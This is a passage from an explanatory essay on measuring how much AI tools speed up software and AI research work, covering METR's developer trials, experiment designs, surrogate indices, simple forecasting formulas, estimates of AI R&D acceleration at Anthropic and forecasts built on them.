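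An invented example shows how this lowers the estimate. A developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts six of them to 1.8 hours each and the other four to half an hour each, so the total falls from 20 hours to 12.8, a reduction of 36%. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial finds a reduction of 10%. Random assignment makes that estimate valid for the six submitted tasks, but not for all ten. Lee bounds cannot correct this, because the missing tasks were never assigned to either group.

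For this reason METR thinks its estimate is likely a lower bound on the true speedup. It also says that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The argument holds only if developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, and those in the first trial were badly wrong about how much AI affected their own speed on average.

There is modest evidence that hours-long trials can misjudge how much AI helps. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data and found an overall speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not estimate the uncertainty. A rough adjustment for missing data raised the overall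 speedup to 20%, but it assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that the missing ones resemble the most successful ones in the data. METR's survey found that up to half of developers withheld some tasks, which is a much weaker claim than half of all tasks being missing. But no adjustment based on submitted tasks can account for a case like the 20-hour task that AI could do in two.

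Other problems make the direction of the bias less certain. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the hardest ones, the tasks finished without AI would be unusually quick, and AI would look less useful than it was. But developers also said they now chose tasks that suited AI. Saving five hours on a task they would otherwise have skipped is worth less than saving five hours on necessary work, so the measured speedup could exaggerate the gain in value. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

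Selection also affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended new work. The 19% slowdown may therefore be too pessimistic even for early-2025 tools.

As one remedy, METR has proposed running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. A developer who refuses to give up AI for half of their work over several months might agree to do so for three days. Higher pay is also easier to afford in a shorter trial, since 24 hours at $150 an hour cost the same as 72 hours at $50. Such a trial would provide less evidence about learning and problems that appear later, but it could include the people and tasks that the longer trial lost.

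Collecting more tasks also does not settle how often AI helps, because each developer does a task only once, either with AI or without it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reanalysed the 246 tasks in METR's first trial and concluded only that AI had helped on between 3% and 82% of them. Lijo put the average slowdown at 19% or 24%, depending on the definition used.

The definition matters more when tasks vary greatly in length. Suppose AI lengthens nine one-hour tasks by 10% and cuts a 20-hour task to 14 hours. A method that weights every task's percentage change equally, as METR's roughly does, shows a slowdown of about 5%, even though total working time falls by 18%, from 29 hours to 23.9.

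### Designs that separate the effects

No single trial can avoid all of these problems, but researchers can choose a design for the effect they most need to measure.

| Design | What it measures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise prior training as well as AI access | Whether practice changes uplift | About four times as many participants |
| Keep one model version throughout | Learning without model improvements | An outdated tool that participants may abandon |
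| Test both groups repeatedly on set tasks | How uplift changes over time | Many comparable tasks, and a control group that avoids AI for months |
| Give teams access in random order and count finished output | The effect including review and teamwork | A comparison that ends once every team has access |
| Set everyone the same project lasting weeks | Uplift on a whole project, without task selection | High pay per participant, and less familiar work |
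| Recruit newcomers as models change | Better models separately from experience | Continual recruitment from a shrinking pool of newcomers |

Researchers could randomly assign half of the participants to practise a kind of work with AI for 40 hours and the other half to practise it without AI. They would then test half of each group with AI and half without it. The invented results below show what researchers could learn by comparing the four groups.

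| Minutes per task at the end (invented) | Tested without AI | Tested with AI | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised without AI | 54 | 50 | 1.08 |
| Practised with AI | 56 | 40 | 1.40 |

The usual trial with newcomers to AI would find an uplift of 1.08. For people who had practised with the tool, uplift is 1.40, but 2 of the 16 minutes they save come from their weaker unaided skill. Comparing people who always had AI with people who never had it gives 54 ÷ 40, or 1.35. A trial that tests whether practice changes uplift must also be larger. *Principles and Guidelines* advises that testing whether one factor changes the effect of another takes about four times as many participants as testing a single effect, so if 200 people were enough to measure average uplift, researchers would need about 800 for this test.

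A long trial can separate the effect of experience from the effect of better models by recruiting new participants throughout. Suppose new participants in January have an uplift of 1.20. In July, people who started in January have an uplift of 1.65 with the latest model, while new participants using the same model have 1.50. The rise from 1.20 to 1.65 is then the product of a factor of 1.25 from better models (1.50 ÷ 1.20) and a factor of 1.10 from experience (1.65 ÷ 1.50).

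This calculation requires the January and July recruits to be similar, which is unlikely if the keenest people sign up first. Researchers could avoid the problem by recruiting everyone in January and choosing start dates at random, but they would still have to keep the later starters away from AI until July. The factor of 1.10 also reflects experience with all the models released between January and July, rather than with any single one.

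Expert A asks what people could eventually do with one released model. To answer that, a trial needs another group that keeps the January model all year. Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners proposed using saved versions of models as one solution. Models with downloadable weights suit this best. But participants have more reason to secretly use newer models as they appear, so a fixed version reduces the bias from model changes and may increase the bias from secret use.

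Testing participants repeatedly would show when the gains appear. Both groups could do set tasks after one, 16 and 64 hours of work, with the AI group using the tool in between. Because the researchers choose the test tasks, participants cannot hold back those that suit AI. In the last session, the researchers could randomly give AI to half of the control group and remove it from half of the AI group. They could then measure whether using AI had improved or weakened participants' unaided skill, as in the training experiment.

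None of these tests covers a whole organisation. To test one, a company could give whole teams access in random order, since colleagues share code and advice, and record how many features each team completes and how much time it spends, including on review and repairs. The company would usually want to give everyone a useful tool within months, so the comparison might end before jobs had changed much. It would also measure the combined effect of the tools, training and management that the company provides, so it could not isolate the effect of one model.

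Set projects also prevent developers from withholding tasks, and METR lists fixed tasks among its options. But projects that last for weeks are expensive. Forty developers working 160 hours each would cost $320,000 at METR's lower rate of pay and $960,000 at its higher one. Participants would also know the work less well than their own projects, and familiarity seems to affect uplift. Another METR option is to have each developer either use AI for everything or go without it. Developers would then be less selective about which tasks they submit, but METR expects even more people to refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise for the same number of developers.

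### How early results change in online experiments

Internet companies have much more experience with long experiments than AI researchers do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects lessons from a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that effects that start positive usually stay positive. At Netflix, for example, a review of 200 experiments found that in 95% of cases, the decision on whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months.

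The size of an effect can change over time. In a Pinterest test, notification badges raised daily users by 7% at first but only 2.5% later. This is the pattern of a novelty effect, in which people respond strongly to something because it is new. At the music service Pandora, by contrast, the effects of showing more advertisements could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. A few effects even reverse. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site than the control group at first, but more after a year.

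Changes over time may not come from novelty or learning. Microsoft's *External Validity of Online Experiments* (2024) examined results that were statistically significant after one week. When analysts added a second week of data, the two-week estimate fell outside the first week's 95% confidence interval 9% of the time. For simple averages and a stable effect, this should happen only about 0.6% of the time. Some of these results had risen or fallen steadily over the first week, as learning or novelty would predict, but many had moved up and down without a trend. In an uplift trial that tests people once in January and once in March, researchers could easily mistake such a fluctuation for learning, which is a reason to test people more than twice.

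Most online experiments test a small change to a service people already know, and measure visits or clicks rather than skill. Sigerson and colleagues report that early results can be poor predictors when a company launches a new product or changes one radically. Giving staff an AI agent is more like launching a new product than making a small change. So the 95% agreement at Netflix offers only limited reassurance, even to an employer who just wants to know whether AI will help. It is even less useful to someone forecasting the speed of AI research, who needs to know the size of the effect.

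### Predicting late results from early ones

A surrogate index is a prediction of a long-run outcome from several early ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine a short experiment with separate records that cover a longer period. The records show how early outcomes relate to the later one. Researchers then apply that relationship to the early effects in the experiment. In the simplest version:

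predicted long-run effect = b₁ × effect on early outcome 1 + b₂ × effect on early outcome 2 + …

Each b is the change in the later outcome associated with a one-unit increase in one early outcome in the records, holding the other early outcomes constant. Suppose a one-month trial finds that AI lets developers complete four more tasks but adds two hours of repairs. Suppose also that in past records, each extra task in a month is associated with six more over the following year, and each extra hour of repairs with three fewer. The index then predicts 4 × 6 − 2 × 3 = 18 more tasks over the following year.

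Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that had nine years of results from four places. They set aside the long-run results from Riverside and used records from the other three places to link early employment and earnings to later employment. Using the first six quarters of data, they predicted an effect in Riverside close to the actual effect over nine years. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar result in business, where an index based on early data soon matched the measured effect on 18-month revenue.

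The method depends on three assumptions. The first is that the experiment compares similar groups, which random assignment ensures. The second, comparability, is that early and late outcomes are related in the same way in the records as in the experiment. The third and most demanding, surrogacy, is that once researchers know a person's early outcomes and background, also knowing whether that person had AI doesn't improve their prediction of the late outcome. Researchers can't test surrogacy with the basic method, because the experiment lacks late outcomes and the records don't show who had AI.

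Learning can violate the surrogacy assumption. Suppose two similar developers each complete 20 tasks in the first month, one with AI and one without, so the index predicts the same future output for both. If the one with AI is still learning the tool, they might complete 26 tasks a month by the end of the year while the other completes 21. The index would then underestimate AI's benefit. It would overestimate the benefit if AI-written code looked fine in the first month but needed more repairs later. Measuring code complexity or the rate of improvement early on could help, but only if the records show how those measures relate to later output.

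Continued access causes a similar problem. A training course ends, but people with AI keep using it after the trial, so it can go on affecting their work in ways that do not appear in the early results. Reorganisation is even harder to predict, because a firm that redesigns its jobs in the ninth month may have had the same first-month output as one that never does. Records from before AI also describe teams with different tasks and review queues, so they may not be comparable with the trial data.

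Collecting more data during a trial cannot show the effect of uses that appear only after it ends. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a two-week experiment in which people use a coding agent for routine debugging. After the agent's release, they also use it to move code to new systems. Researchers can adjust the result if debugging becomes more or less common, but they cannot estimate the agent's effect on moving code if nobody did that during the experiment.

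The records can mislead even when AI affects later output only through the early outcomes. Able developers complete more tasks both in their first month and over the year, so part of the link between early and later output comes from ability. If AI raises an average developer's early output, the later gain may be smaller than the records imply. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), failing to account for such common causes leads to overestimates, and an effect can even be positive early on and negative later. Sigerson and colleagues cite the Pandora experiment as a warning, because methods based on ordinary records often gave biased estimates of its long-run effects and sometimes got the direction wrong.

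Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices that have correctly predicted long-run results in several studies. Building one for AI would require long trials to check the predictions, and an index that worked for autocomplete might fail for agents. But even one year-long trial would be useful, because researchers could compare its final result with their prediction from the first month.

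## From a session result to a long-run forecast

Until researchers run such trials, a forecaster has to build a long-run figure from separate estimates of learning, coordination and repair. A simple formula can combine them. Count the hours that a piece of work would take without AI as 1. Then:

long-run speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p)(1 + c) + p ÷ (s·g) + d)

- p is the share of those hours in which people use AI.
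- s is the uplift ratio from a session.
- g is the factor by which that ratio later grows as people learn the tool. If people with and without AI improve equally, g is 1.
- c is the extra review and coordination, as a share of the hours worked without AI.
- d is the time spent on later repairs, as a share of the original hours.

Without learning, extra coordination or repairs, this reduces to Amdahl's law. The values below are illustrative, and every row starts from a session result of 1.5.

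| Illustrative case | p | g | c | d | Long-run speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps with 40% of the work | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |
| Users also learn the tool | 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.36 |
| Coordination also grows | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Repairs also arrive later | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.11 |
| The firm has reorganised | 0.7 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.63 |

The uplift of 1.5 measured in the session is much too high for the firm in the fourth row and too low for the same firm after it reorganises. People who think short trials overstate uplift and people who think they understate it can therefore both be right about the same trial, over different time horizons.

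But a g of 2 is generous, since uplift at the software company that He and colleagues studied grew by only about 10% after the first month. If g is 1.1, the fourth row falls to 0.99 and the fifth to 1.24, so the session overstates the gain at both horizons. After reorganisation, the long-run speed-up passes 1.5 only if g exceeds about 1.6, and complete beginners might learn enough to reach that.

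Better models could also close the gap. In METR's pilot, people worked 1.8 times as fast with the newer model as with the older one, and 1.8 × 1.1 is about 2. This adjustment is reasonable for an employer who will keep upgrading, but wrong for deciding whether to release a single model, because the extra gain comes from other models.

### How well researchers know each input

Researchers know s best because they measure it directly in a session, but measuring it more precisely would not improve the forecast much. Doubling s to 3 raises the speed-up in the fourth row only from 1.11 to 1.20, whereas raising p from 0.4 to 0.7 increases it to 1.55.

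Firms can estimate today's p from time records and usage logs, but usage logs may overstate it because heavy use, such as that of Copilot in meetings, does not always save time. Any figure for p after a reorganisation is mostly a guess. For g, there are a few estimates of growth after the first month and almost none for the weeks before that.

Some evidence on c comes from the revised study by Chen and Stratton, who estimated that firms put 43.4% more labour into review while resolving 13.7% more issues, or about 26% more review per issue. In the invented project, where review took 15 of the 70 hours outside coding, that would add about four hours, making c 0.06. Meetings and handovers could raise c further.

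The least certain input is d. The handover experiment by Borg and colleagues and the study of Cursor projects give conflicting evidence about it, and the right value also depends on how long the product stays in use.

The formula leaves out the effort of reorganising, so it misses the initial dip in a productivity J-curve. It also covers only a fixed amount of work, but people with AI often take on new tasks that may not be worth much. In a survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how long tasks take, and value, meaning what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. A forecast of finished work needs the figure for value.

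### A model with an explicit learning term

*Position* proposes a more detailed model of AI in organisations. Its learning term is:

λ = 1 − e^(−ρτ)

τ is the time since a person started using AI, and ρ is how fast that person learns. λ is the share of the AI's potential contribution that the person has learned to obtain, so it starts at 0 and approaches 1, like an exponential practice curve. Leaving out differences in people's ability, output on an assisted task is:

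output = what the person produces alone + λ × Ω × the AI's potential contribution

Ω lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the organisation lets AI reach the people doing the work. It is high when specialists, managers and users work towards the same goal, and low when layers of hierarchy separate them.

Suppose a person alone produces 1 unit per hour, AI could add at most 1.5 more, and ρ is 0.1 per hour of use. In a session without organisational barriers, λ is 0.33 at hour 4 and output is about 1.5 units per hour. At hour 64, λ is almost 1 and output is about 2.5. The AI's contribution has tripled, but g is only 1.67 (2.5 ÷ 1.5) because the person's own contribution is unchanged. If the person works at a firm where Ω is 0.5, output at hour 64 is 1.75.

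The model also has a term, F, for how far an organisation adapts its goals to what AI can do. If AI could help with 70% of a firm's tasks and F is 0.57, the firm uses it on 40% of them. This resembles the step from a p of 0.4 to a p of 0.7, except that *Position* counts tasks instead of hours.

The two calculations differ mainly in how they treat losses. λ and Ω can reduce AI's contribution to zero but can't make it negative, and the model has no separate term for later repairs, so it is poorly suited to a team that AI slows down. *Position* gives no measured values for its terms and calls for studies that follow organisations as they adopt AI.

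### From faster tasks to faster AI research

Forecasters of AI progress need several more steps. Faster work on individual tasks raises a researcher's total output. More output helps researchers find better ways to train models, but they need computing power to test their ideas. Better methods and larger training runs then improve the models.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough formula for the middle step:

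research speed = (researchers' speed)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Redwood Research assumes that doubling both researchers' speed and their computing power doubles the speed of research. If researchers do everything four times as fast but have no more computing power, research goes only about 2.15 times as fast, because they can think of more experiments than they can run. Redwood Research also assumes that better methods account for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast.

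The table applies the same steps to three starting points. The first assumes that METR's pilot task represents 40% of a researcher's work, an invented figure.

| Starting point | Researchers' speed | Research speed | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1.8-fold gain on 40% of the work | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| Eight times as much code (Kwa) | 2.83 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| Everything four times as fast | 4.00 | 2.15 | about 1.75 |

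The result depends heavily on the exponents. With Redwood Research's values, researchers must become about 5.3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Redwood also considers exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 for researchers' speed somewhat plausible. Researchers would have to become about 3.7 times as fast with an exponent of 0.7, and about 21 times as fast with 0.3.

The second row starts from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and takes the square root of 8, which gives a gain of about 2.8. Amdahl's law, which assumes a fixed mix of work, would cap the gain at 2. Kwa argues that the mix must have changed, because total code could not have risen eightfold if each unit of research still needed the same amount of code and other work took as long as before.

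But the extra code may be worth less. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, its real output rose only 4.4-fold, and in a version of Kwa's model where AI helps less with important code, researchers work 1.84 to 2.08 times as fast. Researchers also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand.

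Asking staff how much AI helps does not solve the problem, because "uplift" can mean several things. Redwood Research distinguishes three meanings, which are how much faster everyone would have to work at everything to match AI's benefit, how many more people the company would have to hire (which helps less), and how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. In April, it put the first measure at about 1.55 for Anthropic, although an Anthropic survey had produced a figure of 4. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed.

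### Measuring progress directly

A forecaster can skip most of these steps by measuring how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this using internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed records of benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

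METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with clear goals about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

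Other analyses of the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could fit a steady pace with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that the unreleased internal models do not fit this pattern.

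METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Readers cannot check much of this reasoning. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Bot Mutiny, this included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, because METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing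 power between safety and model capabilities.

Even so, this approach has a large advantage over extrapolating from sessions. A year of measured progress already includes the effects of learning, review, failed experiments and limited computing power, so nobody has to estimate p, g, c or d. But there is no control arm, such as an otherwise identical Anthropic without AI, so the 80% is a judgement. An hours-long trial can measure what AI caused through random assignment, but only on a small piece of work.

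The index also measures only part of what a model can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two that led its capabilities index. Twice the progress on well-specified tasks may therefore mean less than twice the progress on ordinary research work.

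Anthropic said in April that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress. By November, METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

Direct measurement can also check estimates of researchers' speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates what a doubling of overall progress would require. Training compute is growing at its old rate, so training methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If researchers' speed and computing power for experiments matter equally, researchers would have to be four to nine times as fast.

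Cotra raises this to perhaps ten because the easiest discoveries come first. Faster progress uses them up sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Anthropic staff informally report a similar uplift of about 12. But both figures are very uncertain, and METR had already found the company's earlier staff survey unreliable.

### How the AI Futures Project uses uplift

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was already using uplift to forecast automation before METR's assessment appeared. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how quickly coding uplift minus 1 doubles, then extends the trend to the point where AI can replace a company's software engineers.

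An error in the starting figure can shift such a forecast by a year or more. Suppose uplift minus 1 doubles every six months. From a starting uplift of 1.5, the forecast reaches 2 after six months and 3 after a year. If the true starting uplift is 1.11, as in the fourth row of the first table, uplift takes about 13 months to reach 1.5.

The group's November update relies more on METR's measurement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI is making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They get this figure by adding 80% of an increase of 0.9, or 0.72, to a baseline of 1. They then use several methods to forecast when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

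| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the trend in staff's self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much research work Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend recent gains in choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Keep only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Taking everything into account, the forecasters all think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's assessment was their most important single source of evidence.

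The last method starts with a model that produces many possible futures and discards those that do not match the measurement. Before METR's assessment, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The February date therefore comes from futures to which the model had given a very low probability. Keeping only futures that also show a speed-up of 1.2 in May makes the forecast later. Lifland and colleagues looked for why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions, and they warn that their quick analysis may contain errors.

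### Objections to the forecast

The most direct objection comes from Tadepalli (2026), who argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for experiments. Counting the added computing power separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

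Redwood Research's formula shows why. If researchers' speed and computing power for experiments both double, research goes twice as fast. Doubling researchers' speed alone would make research only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, which is less than half the gain. METR's confidence about training compute does not answer this objection, because companies also use computing power for smaller experiments.

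Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from the company's incentives, so the true share could be higher or lower. Someone could also credit AI with part of the computing power's effect, because faster researchers made the extra experiments worth running. But a forecaster has to estimate the two effects separately, because if progress needs both AI and computing power, better AI will speed it up less in a year when the company cannot get enough chips.

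Estimates of progress in training methods are also weak. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the usual statistical assumptions could change these estimates by close to a factor of ten. Much of the apparent progress may come from better data, or from a few methods that help more in larger training runs. If so, the division into two-thirds methods and one-third computing power could be badly wrong, and so could any estimate of researchers' speed that depends on it.

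A doubled pace over one year also doesn't show that the pace will keep rising. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. There is still good reason to think that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but these objections make the forecast's exact dates much less certain.

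### One determined person

Someone assessing misuse needs different inputs than an employer does. A person working alone has no colleagues to coordinate with, so c may be close to zero. In *Position*'s terms, Ω and F can both be close to 1, because this person doesn't need anyone's approval to change goals or methods. If the project only has to work once, d may also be close to zero.

The value of p depends on the project. AI can help with much of a project that is mainly reading, planning and programming, but with less of one where most of the time goes on physical work. The table again uses a session result of 1.5 and invented values.

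| Illustrative user | p | g | c | d | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm before reorganising | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.11 |
| One person, mainly computer work, no further learning | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.30 |
| One person, mainly computer work | 0.7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.88 |
| One person, mainly physical work | 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 |

Using the firm's 1.11 for someone who mainly does computer work would be a large error, and it could change the forecast of whether the person finishes. Suppose the project would take 15 months without AI but the person can keep going for only 12. With a speed-up of 1.15, the project takes 13 months and the person runs out of time, but with 1.88 it takes eight. The ratio does not apply to steps that the person could never complete without AI.

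The value of g needs the most care because an average can hide the fastest learners. Suppose one user in 20 reaches a g of 3 and the others reach 1.1. The average, about 1.2, would be useful to the employer. On a project of mainly computer work, a g of 1.2 gives a speed-up of about 1.45, while a g of 3 gives about 2.2. A trial with 20 participants might include only one fast learner, or none, and its average would be a poor guide to what a fast learner could do.
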